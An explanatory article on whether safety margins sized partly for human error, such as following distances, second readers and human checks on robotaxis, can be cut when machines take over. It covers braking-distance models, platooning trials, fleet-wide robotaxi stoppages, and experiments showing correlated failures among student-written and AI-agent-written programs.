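# Removing safety margins built for human error when AI takes over

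## What safety margins protect against

A safety margin is any reserve of distance, time, capacity or checking beyond what normal operation needs. Air traffic rules keep aircraft further apart than a smooth flight requires, grid operators hold generating capacity ready in case a power station fails, and many breast-screening programmes have two doctors examine the same X-ray. Many such margins date from when people did the work, and part of each one compensates for slow reactions, tiredness and overlooked details. When a machine takes over, that part can look like waste, and companies and regulators have often cut the margin or proposed cutting it. Whether a cut is safe depends on what else the margin protects against. That can be hard to establish, because distance and spare strength protect against many kinds of trouble at once, and there may be no record of which ones.

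### The gap between two cars

The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the British government's guidance for road users, advises drivers on fast roads to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Part of that gap allows for the driver's reaction time, the delay between a hazard appearing, such as brake lights, and the driver starting to respond. The car keeps moving at full speed during this delay, and the distance it covers is called the "thinking distance". At 20 mph, the Code's chart, which the learner-driver site Mock Theory Test reproduces, allows 6 metres for thinking distance and another 6 for braking. A car at 20 mph covers 6 metres in about two thirds of a second, so the chart's reaction time takes up only a third of the two-second gap. At 70 mph, the gap is about 63 metres long, and the car travels 21 of them in the same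 reaction time.

The other 42 metres are partly for drivers who react more slowly than the chart assumes. Oxfordshire County Council's road safety advice says that tiredness, distraction, alcohol and drugs lengthen reaction time, while worn brakes or tyres, poor road surfaces and bad weather lengthen braking distance. The Highway Code tells drivers to at least double the gap on a wet road and to make it up to ten times longer on ice. A computer that reacted in a tenth of a second would still need extra room to brake in these conditions, because its tyres would have no more grip.

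The gap also helps people in neither car. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2019 Edition* (2019), a report from a US think tank that favours light regulation, sorts American rules against following too closely into four types. One type requires "sufficient space to enter and occupy without danger", so that a third vehicle can pull in. Pennsylvania has a gap rule specifically for platoons, which are groups of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. According to ITS America's *Addressing the Patchwork* (2023), each vehicle must stay at least 40 feet from the next when crossing a bridge. The rule is probably meant to limit the weight on the span, which is the same whether a person or a computer is driving.

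The think tank proposes exempting automated platoons entirely from rules against following too closely. Marc Scribner, who wrote the proposal's 2017 edition, told Fleet Owner's *Report state laws need changing to support platooning AVs* that the rules were "entirely reasonable at the time they were passed" but now hinder platooning. West Virginia Code's *Platooning* section grants such an exemption to all but the first vehicle in a platoon. It allows platoons of up to three vehicles, normally on interstates and other limited-access highways, and operators must file a plan, which the state can reject. An exemption like this lifts the whole rule, although the driver's reaction, which automation has replaced, was only one of the things the rule allowed for.

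Automation does not have to shrink the gap between vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, behind a car that started, cruised and then stopped hard. There were no collisions in 120 runs. The median of the shortest time gap in each cruise was 8.5 seconds, while the upper limit of the range the testers classed as normal was 2.2 seconds. The shorter gaps proposed for platooning are a choice, usually made to save fuel or road space, and that choice needs its own justification.

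### Margins, factors and barriers

Structural engineers use the word margin more narrowly, to mean capacity minus load, as defined on a Taylor & Francis page. A beam that can carry 30 tonnes and has to carry 20 has a margin of 10 tonnes. A safety factor expresses the same reserve as a ratio, here 1.5. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson uses both terms. He calls the minimum distance between aircraft a margin because it adds a fixed amount, and says that a bridge that can resist twice its greatest expected load has a safety factor of 2.

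A safety barrier is a separate safeguard meant to work when the one before it has failed. Hansson's example is Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, which puts the waste in a copper canister, surrounds the canister with clay, and buries both deep in rock. If the canister fails for a reason the calculations left out, the clay may still contain the waste. Similarly, a second reader of an X-ray may catch what the first missed. Unlike a stretch of empty road, a barrier adds little protection if whatever got past the first safeguard also gets past the second.

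Engineers set the size of these reserves largely by experience. The German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. The usual factor for aircraft structures is 1.5. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014), a set of NASA slides, traces that figure to US Air Corps requirements of 1930. The argument for it then was that aircraft with roughly that much spare strength were flying safely, and nobody could justify the number statistically.

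*Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's essay, points out that a long run without failures persuades some people to keep the factor of safety and others that it is too generous and could be lowered slightly. A good record alone cannot settle the matter because it does not show which hazards the margin has been protecting against.

### The five sources of failure

Hansson takes from the structural engineering literature a list of what safety factors are there to compensate for:

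1. loads higher than the designers foresaw
2. materials worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. failure mechanisms that may be unknown
5. human error, for instance in design

Only the fifth item on the list concerns people, mostly designers. *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia entry with the same list, describes it as error "in design or calculations". A driver who brakes late makes a different kind of error. Structure magazine (2015), in an article on why structures fail, distinguishes slips, lapses and mistakes. In the usual sense, a slip is an action that comes out wrong, a lapse is a forgotten step, and a mistake is a faulty plan carried out as intended. The driver's gap and the second reader deal largely with slips and lapses on the job, which are momentary, whereas a designer's error stays in the finished product and affects everyone who uses it.

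Replacing an operator with a machine therefore removes a weakness that Hansson's list barely covers. The risks in the first four entries remain the same, and the fifth may even grow, because people can make mistakes when designing the software.

### Whether a safety factor covers human error

Some engineers would remove the fifth entry. Brehm and Hertle (2021) argue in a conference paper, *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors: a case against the common approach*, that human error causes by far the larger share of structural failures and that safety factors, by the nature of such error, do not cover it. Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel (2017) had already written in *Influence of human error on structural reliability* that the clear majority of failures came from an error in the design or on the building site, rather than from an unusually high load or unusually weak material.

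Modlin and Zipay reach a similar conclusion about aircraft in their NASA slides. They say the 1.5 factor covers loads above the design limit and parts that are thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover errors in analysis or modelling, bad design practice, or holes drilled in the wrong place. It also excludes variation in materials, which engineers handle with separate statistical rules. This contradicts the second entry in Hansson's list as well as the fifth, and at least partly contradicts the third.

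Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of a safety factor rather than its effect. Suppose a bridge has a factor of 2, and a design error reduces its strength by 40%. It can still carry 1.2 times its greatest expected load, so it stands. If the error reduces its strength by 60%, it can carry only 0.8 times that load and may fall. Spare strength protects against errors up to a certain size, whatever their cause and whether or not the people who wrote the design code had errors in mind. It does not protect against larger errors or make errors less frequent.

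*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, states that the partial safety factors in modern codes, which are set separately for loads and materials, do not account for human error, though a generous enough margin will cover some of its effects. The review also cites an earlier conclusion that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error".

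Brehm and Hertle are right about how codes derive their numbers, and right that a bigger safety factor is a poor remedy for bad work. But their failure statistics are weaker evidence against Hansson than they seem. According to Ren and colleagues, many studies attribute 60 to 90% of structural failures to human error, but those studies only look at structures that failed. When spare strength absorbs an error, the building stands and the error mostly goes uncounted. The figures could therefore be the same even if safety factors caught nearly all small errors and only gross ones got through. Ren and colleagues also complain that investigators in construction tend to stop once they have found a person to blame, without asking about the budget, the schedule or the missing check that made the error likely. This partly explains the high share of failures attributed to human error.

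For automation, this means that margins and checks are poor substitutes for each other. Modlin and Zipay can leave workshop errors out of the 1.5 factor because they expect quality inspectors to catch those errors. An organisation that reduces the margin because it trusts its checks, and later reduces the checks because the margin has never been needed, loses the protection of both.

### Risk, uncertainty and what the calculation leaves out

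Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and of *uncertainty* when they are unknown or known only roughly. Roulette is the textbook case of risk. Uncertainty also includes cases where some of the possible outcomes are unknown. Hansson argues that nearly all real decisions involve uncertainty, and that engineers who treat one as a matter of risk are choosing to simplify it.

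Often the simplification does no harm. The failure rate of a valve that factories have used for decades is known well enough to treat as a probability. But Hansson notes that adequate probabilities are hard to find for complex new software and for how people will respond to a new device. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later, which offset some of the added safety.

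Even well-studied quantities become uncertain at the extremes. Tests on a material may fail to show whether its strength follows a gamma or a lognormal distribution, two bell-like curves that nearly coincide in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails, where failures happen. The last three entries on Hansson's list are harder still to account for, because they concern errors in the theory or in its use, and it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for its own possible errors. For the same reason, he thinks a ship should carry lifeboats even if an analysis shows that it cannot sink. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) treats the two methods as complementary. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare measures, and safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

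An *unmodelled failure* is one whose mechanism is missing from the calculation used to set or cut a margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) entry gives the example of car airbags. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. On the road, airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, and engineers reduced the injuries only by studying real accidents. A reserve will not stop every failure of this kind. *Factors of safety* cites the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which twisted itself apart in the wind in 1940 through a mechanism its designers had not considered. Extra strength against a steady load does little to stop an oscillation that keeps growing.

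A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause makes several components or checks fail together. The Stanford entry gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall. A single fire could destroy all three, or a single maintenance mistake could disable them, so they may give far less protection than three valves that fail independently.

Human errors can also share a cause, such as fog or bad training, but a driver who faints stops only one car. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service reportedly stopped in live traffic in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology report, put the number at 80 to 100 and described several rear-end collisions with the stopped cars.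 It blamed a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered each car's programmed response of stopping where it was. Police had given only "system failure" as a preliminary cause, and Baidu had still not published an explanation when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on the service's partial return in September.

If the lost connection was the cause, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is a reasonable precaution for one car with a fault, but a hundred cars stopping at once on a city's main roads created a hazard, and the drivers behind them had to rely on whatever gap they had left. A draft Chinese national standard, completed that June, would require a driving system to use its onboard equipment to handle a lost connection. That would address one shared cause of failure, but cars running the same software could still share a software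 fault.

### The cases

Engineers, companies and regulators have made or proposed similar exchanges in other fields. The cases differ in how much of the safety margin was there to cover human weakness and how much anyone knows about what the rest protects against.

| Margin | Human limitation it was partly sized for | Machine that takes over | What someone cut or proposed to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
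| Gap between vehicles | Slow or distracted reactions | Automated following in platoons | Rules against following too closely |
| Double reading: two people examine the same medical image, and a further review settles disagreements | A reader overlooking a finding | Image-reading AI | The second human reader |
| Separation minimum: the smallest distance that air traffic rules allow between two aircraft | Delay and imprecision of pilots and controllers | Automated flight and spacing systems | Part of the distance |
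| Operating reserve: generating capacity kept ready to replace power that is suddenly lost | Errors in human forecasts | Forecasting software | Part of the reserve |
| A separate safeguard behind an operator | Slips and lapses | Control software | The separate safeguard |
| A colleague's approval of a code change or other action | A programmer's oversights | AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions | The human approval |

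## Following distance: what the braking models include and leave out

The two-second rule is a rule of thumb for human drivers. An automated car needs a following distance that its software can compute, which engineers calculate from how far it and the car ahead travel while braking.

### Deriving the safe gap

Suppose one car follows another at the same speed, and the front car brakes hard until it stops. The rear car keeps going at full speed for the length of its reaction time, then brakes and covers its own stopping distance. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. So the gap must be at least the distance covered during the reaction time, plus the follower's stopping distance, minus the leader's. A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v stops after v²/2b, which gives:

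gap = vρ + v²/2b_r − v²/2b_f

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the reaction time, and b_r and b_f are the braking rates of the rear and front cars.

At 30 metres per second (m/s), about 67 mph, a leader braking at 8 m/s² stops in 56.25 m and a follower braking at 6 m/s² stops in 75 m. The follower needs the 18.75 m difference as part of its gap, whether a human or an AI is driving. The rest of the gap depends on the follower's reaction time.

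| Follower | Reaction time | Distance covered while reacting | Allowance for weaker brakes | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 s | 45 m | 18.75 m | 63.75 m |
| Machine | 0.1 s | 3 m | 18.75 m | 21.75 m |
| Machine whose sensors drop out for one second | 1.1 s | 33 m | 18.75 m | 51.75 m |

The gap for a human driver is 2.1 seconds of travel, close to the two seconds the Highway Code recommends. Replacing the driver appears to free 42 m of road.

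Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, gave a more general version of this formula. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its minimum safe distance is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

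The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ: the rear car's reaction time, which the paper calls response time
- a_max,accel: the most the rear car might accelerate before it reacts
- a_min,brake: the least braking the rear car will then apply
- a_max,brake: the hardest braking expected of the front car

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With equal speeds and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the simple one above. Acceleration adds much more distance when the driver reacts slowly. If the rear car might be speeding up at 2 m/s² when the front car starts braking, the human gap in the example grows by 18 m and the machine gap by only 1 m.

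Because the front car brakes harder, the rear car is the faster one after their speeds match, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. To prove the following distance safe, it is enough to check that some gap remains at the end. RSS also requires the rear car to respond when the gap falls below d_min. It has ρ seconds to react and must then brake by at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that obeys this rule will never run into the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not roll backwards or brake harder than a_max,brake.

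The paper proposes that regulators choose these values. Setting a_max,brake very high makes the guarantee more dependable but the driving timid. At the extreme, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which in the example requires a gap of 78 m even for a machine. The paper also notes that a robotic car can usually react sooner and brake more effectively than a person, so a regulator could assume a shorter reaction time and harder braking for it. If the follower in the example could brake at 8 m/s², like the leader, the second term would vanish and the formula would allow a gap of 3 m at 67 mph.

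### What the proof takes for granted

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish *functional safety*, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from *nominal safety*, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software are working without error. RSS covers only nominal safety, so its proof doesn't cover a sensor dropout. The proof also doesn't cover wrong measurements. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critique of RSS, points out that the equations need correct data about the situation as well as correct physics.

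Nobody chose the human gap with sensor faults in mind, but its extra 42 m also covers a one-second sensor dropout. An automated car that kept the human gap would have 12 m to spare after the dropout. At the machine gap, it would be 30 m short and would hit the car ahead at a relative speed of about 12 m/s (27 mph).

A designer could fairly reply that a dropout matters only if it coincides with hard braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car loses its sensors for one second every 100 hours and brakes hard every 10 hours. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 3.6 million hours. One owner would almost certainly never experience this, but a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would see it about once a year. Dropouts and hard braking may well be related, though, since heavy spray can blind a sensor on the same wet road that makes the car ahead brake.

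The usual remedy is a second sensing system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving. They say confirming this would take about thirty billion miles of road testing, which would have to restart after every change to the planning software. They propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each missed a hazard once in about 32,000 hours, and no common cause could blind both, they would both miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could then check each subsystem with far less data.

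The assumed braking rates can also be wrong. If the follower brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6, it needs another 15 m. If a wet road halves both cars' braking, the 18.75 m allowance doubles. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* observes that few people would want to use a car that always kept a worst-case distance, long enough for an icy hill. It proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow, strictly bounded sets and proving the car safe in each. The car must then identify which set it is in, and if it misjudges the road surface, the gap can again be too short.

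### The case for very short gaps

Supporters of platooning want gaps much shorter than the machine's 21.75 m, partly to increase road capacity. At 30 m/s, with cars 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,570 cars an hour at the human gap and about 4,040 at the machine gap. Platoons of eight cars, with 6.5 m between cars and a human-sized gap between platoons, would carry about 5,800. Supporters also want to save fuel, because vehicles that travel close together meet less air resistance.

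The third argument is about safety, and it is less obvious. If two cars are almost touching when the front one brakes, the rear one hits it before their speeds have had time to diverge. The example's braking rates give these differences in speed at impact:

| Gap at 30 m/s | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.9 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 6.5 m | 5.1 m/s | 9.2 m/s |
| 16 m | 8.0 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
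| 21.75 m | no collision | 12.0 m/s |
| 51.75 m | no collision | no collision |

Collisions are most severe at intermediate gaps, which are long enough for a speed difference to build up but too short for the following vehicle to stop in time. On these figures, a sensor dropout leads to a gentler collision at a 2 m gap than at a 21.75 m gap.

But the argument assumes that the leader slows down by braking. If the leader instead runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, a machine following 2 m behind hits the leader at the full 30 m/s. From 21.75 m it hits at 26 m/s, and from the old distance of 63.75 m at 13 m/s. Even a light bump at motorway speed can push a car out of its lane, and there are more vehicles close behind. The low-speed argument is sound for emergencies in which the leader brakes, which are probably the most common kind.

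### Demonstrations, trials and rules

In August 1997, California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, ran eight Buicks as a platoon on express lanes of Interstate 15 near San Diego. The cars drove at about 60 mph with 6.5 m between them, steering by magnets in the road and exchanging data by radio. The runs showed that computers could hold such a gap, but a few days on a separate lane were not enough to establish how often the equipment would fail in years of ordinary traffic.

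Later work moved to lorries, where fuel is a large share of the cost. In 2014 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested two lorries at gaps of 20 to 75 feet (6 to 23 m) and measured combined fuel savings of 3.7 to 6.4%. In 2018 and 2019 the manufacturer MAN and the haulier DB Schenker ran platoons on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg, with gaps of 15 to 21 m, and reported savings of 3 to 4%. The manufacturer Daimler gave up on platooning in early 2019. It said the savings were smaller than expected even in perfect conditions, and shrank further whenever a platoon broke up and the lorries had to accelerate to rejoin it.

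These savings are small compared with the safety margin lost. At 80 km/h, a lorry covers 15 m in about 0.7 seconds, so the follower must start braking within that time to avoid a collision, even if both lorries brake equally well. They may not. If the leader can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower, perhaps with a heavier load, at 5 m/s², the difference alone uses up 8 m of the gap. German law normally requires lorries at motorway speeds to stay 50 m apart.

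UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, sets a minimum gap that rises with speed, reaching 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the car must follow the rules of the country it is in. At the braking rates in the earlier example, a machine travelling at 60 km/h would need only 7.5 m and a human driver about 31 m, so the regulation makes little allowance for the computer's faster reactions. The United States has no equivalent regulation. Gioino (2026) noted in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the United States had no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles, only a draft bill. The states set their own rules on following distance, and some, like West Virginia, have exempted platoons from their usual rule.

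### Lines of vehicles

RSS considers each pair of neighbouring cars separately. This is enough to ensure that no car hits the one ahead in a line where every car keeps d_min. Platoons lose this guarantee when they run closer than d_min, and their safety then depends on how the whole line behaves.

One danger is that a small disturbance grows as it passes down a line of cars. Suppose the first car slows briefly by 1 m/s, and each follower slows by 10% more than the car ahead of it. The tenth follower then slows by 2.6 m/s, and in a longer line some car eventually has to brake hard. If each follower slowed by 10% less than the car ahead, the tenth would slow by only 0.35 m/s. Engineers call a line *string stable* when disturbances shrink in this way. *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (Gunter and colleagues, 2021) measured seven car models from 2018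 that could follow the car ahead automatically, and found that none was string stable. Each would pass a two-car test at its chosen gap, because the problem appears only when several of them drive in a row.

Platoons usually use radio to keep braking delays from adding up. If the leader broadcasts that it is braking, all the followers can start within about a tenth of a second. Without radio, each has to detect that the car ahead is slowing. If that takes half a second, the eighth car in a platoon starts braking 3.5 seconds after the first. The PATH cars' 6.5 m gap allowed for a delay of about a quarter of a second, so a platoon like theirs would have to spread out as soon as its radio link failed. Interference or a faulty transmitter could cut off every follower at once, and they would all need more room at the same time.

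A similar dependence arises when part of the driving software runs on computers outside the vehicle. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the RSS distances to that arrangement. Network delay then becomes part of the car's reaction time, and many cars may share the network.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Large fleets of driverless taxis have already stopped together, which shows that a single cause can act on many vehicles at once. A following-distance formula for two cars leaves this out. Short gaps did not cause any of the stoppages described here, and longer gaps would not have prevented them.

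On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and slowed the replies.

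Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55. The company cautioned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for a reply.

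The confirmation request was itself a safety margin, a human check that Waymo said it had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. Its weak point was capacity. If ten remote workers each needed 30 seconds per request, they could clear 1,200 an hour. At 1,100 requests an hour the cars would barely wait, but at 1,500 the queue would grow by 300 every hour, and after one hour a new request would wait 15 minutes. Waymo has not published its real numbers. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March how many remote workers it had for each car. A check like this works well when cars run into difficulty one at a time, but not when a power cut affects them all at once.

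The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was meant to resolve problems left by the confirmation requests, but it had the same weakness. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. SFMTA warned that its records were incomplete, because staff had put emergencies ahead of paperwork, and that it could not fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

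The robotaxis also blocked one another, as shown in images cited by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

After its human check was overloaded, Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests. It can now also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request human confirmation less often. Using the check less is probably right for this hazard, since the cars crossed many dark signals without trouble. But cars in a marked region will rely more on their own software, which is the same in all of them. The city instead asked regulators for emergency plans that companies draw up with local agencies, test in exercises and expand as their fleets grow.

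### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 without a power cut. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that the stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. and that the city's fleet had over 1,000 cars. Police said that passengers had got out safely, though Gioino reported that some had been trapped for up to two hours. One passenger, whose account FintecDaily relayed, saw a message on a screen saying that help would arrive within about five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come, and a customer service worker blamed a network fault.

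Baidu has said very little about the Wuhan stoppage. On an earnings call in May, its chief executive, Robin Li, did not mention Wuhan but spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" (Benzinga, *Full Transcript*, 2026). If he meant the stoppage, his remark supports the view that a small trial would not have revealed the problem. Outsiders cannot check this without a published cause.

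Chinese regulators treated the Baidu outage as a concern for the whole industry. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, and officials from three agencies met representatives of the cities that had robotaxis or were running trials, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reported that some cities later resumed issuing permits.

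Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, citing Wired, described one of the Wuhan crashes, in which a driver rear-ended a stranded taxi after the car in front swerved around it at the last moment. The safe-gap formula assumes that the leader brakes, which gives the follower the leader's stopping distance as extra room. If the leader instead swerves and reveals a stationary car, that room is gone. A machine in the earlier example would then need 78 m to stop. A human driver would need 120 m, and even the generous human gap is little more than half of that.

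Cars with a shared fault sometimes keep moving. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a Waymo recall after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) described cars that ran out of charge in San Francisco and blocked traffic. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, Waymo had been tracking the storm and had already reduced its fleet. It paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that was disabled.

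## Experiments on whether machines fail together

The stoppages had outside triggers, a power cut in San Francisco and reportedly a lost connection in Wuhan. Machines can also fail together because they make the same mistakes. This matters most where one machine is supposed to catch another's errors.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Two checks are *independent* if one missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. If two independent checks each miss 1 error in 100, both miss 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a faulty software component that both use, that cause alone lets 1 error in 1,000 past both. Coincidences among the other misses raise the total to about 1 in 925, almost eleven times the independent rate.

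Adding more checks of the same kind does little about this. Three independent checks would together let through 1 error in a million, but three that share this cause would let through about 1 in 999. Improving each check separately also helps little. Halving the misses that each check makes on its own cuts the errors that get past a pair of checks from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 980, while halving the shared misses cuts them to about 1 in 1,700.

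Mobileye's plan for two sensing subsystems, each missing a hazard about once in 32,000 hours, depends heavily on their misses being independent. If one in a thousand of each subsystem's misses had a shared cause, both would miss a hazard about once in 31 million hours instead of once in a billion. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be this reliable. Measuring these joint failures directly would take as much driving as the plan was meant to save.

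Failures can also coincide without any shared fault. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled programs that different people write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, so let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², because their programmers worked separately. Averaging over all inputs gives:

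P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is the chance that one program fails on a random input. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. It is zero, and the programs therefore fail independently, only if every case is equally hard.

The same formula applies to checks. Suppose that 10% of cases are hard, and that each check misses one in ten of the hard cases and none of the rest. Each check then misses a fraction p = 0.01 of all cases. If the checks failed independently, the chance that both miss a case would be p², or 0.0001. The actual chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, which is ten times as high, because any case the first check misses must be a hard one, and the second check misses one in ten of those.

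Similarly, majority voting reduces errors only on inputs that most programs get right. If three programs each fail on an input with independent probability θ, the majority is wrong with probability 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. Voting therefore lowers the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.028 on an easy input, but raises it from 0.6 to 0.648 on an input that most programs get wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs from different populations, replacing the variance in difficulty with the covariance between difficulty for one population and difficulty for the other, which can be zero or even negative. If different cases were hard for people and for machines, a person and a machine could both miss the same error less often than they would if they failed independently.

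### Programs written by students and by AI agents

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by running several separately written versions and taking the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. People who predicted how well the method would work often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

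Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program had to check 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with a well-tested reference program's.

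Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126 inputs.

Some students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but forgot the 180-degree case. However, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reported that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the program. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead one to expect this.

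Supporters of N-version programming had blamed the result on poor development methods. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the one these critics favoured, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each to write the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 admission tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

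That comparison understates the overlap. The expected figure is high mainly because one program failed 10,469 times, so its failures would often have coincided with those of other programs by chance. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues calculated an expected 5 joint failures but counted 419.

Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If three points lie almost in a line 10 cm long, a circle about 10 cm across contains them, while the circle through all three may be many metres wide. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, and 81 of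 these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

| Out of a million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

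Voting helped in both experiments. Among the agents' programs, 68% of all possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But more than half of the average of 387 comes from the one very bad program, which two sound programs can outvote. When two of the three programs had the geometry mistake, their wrong answer won the vote, and the group could fail on as many as 419 inputs.

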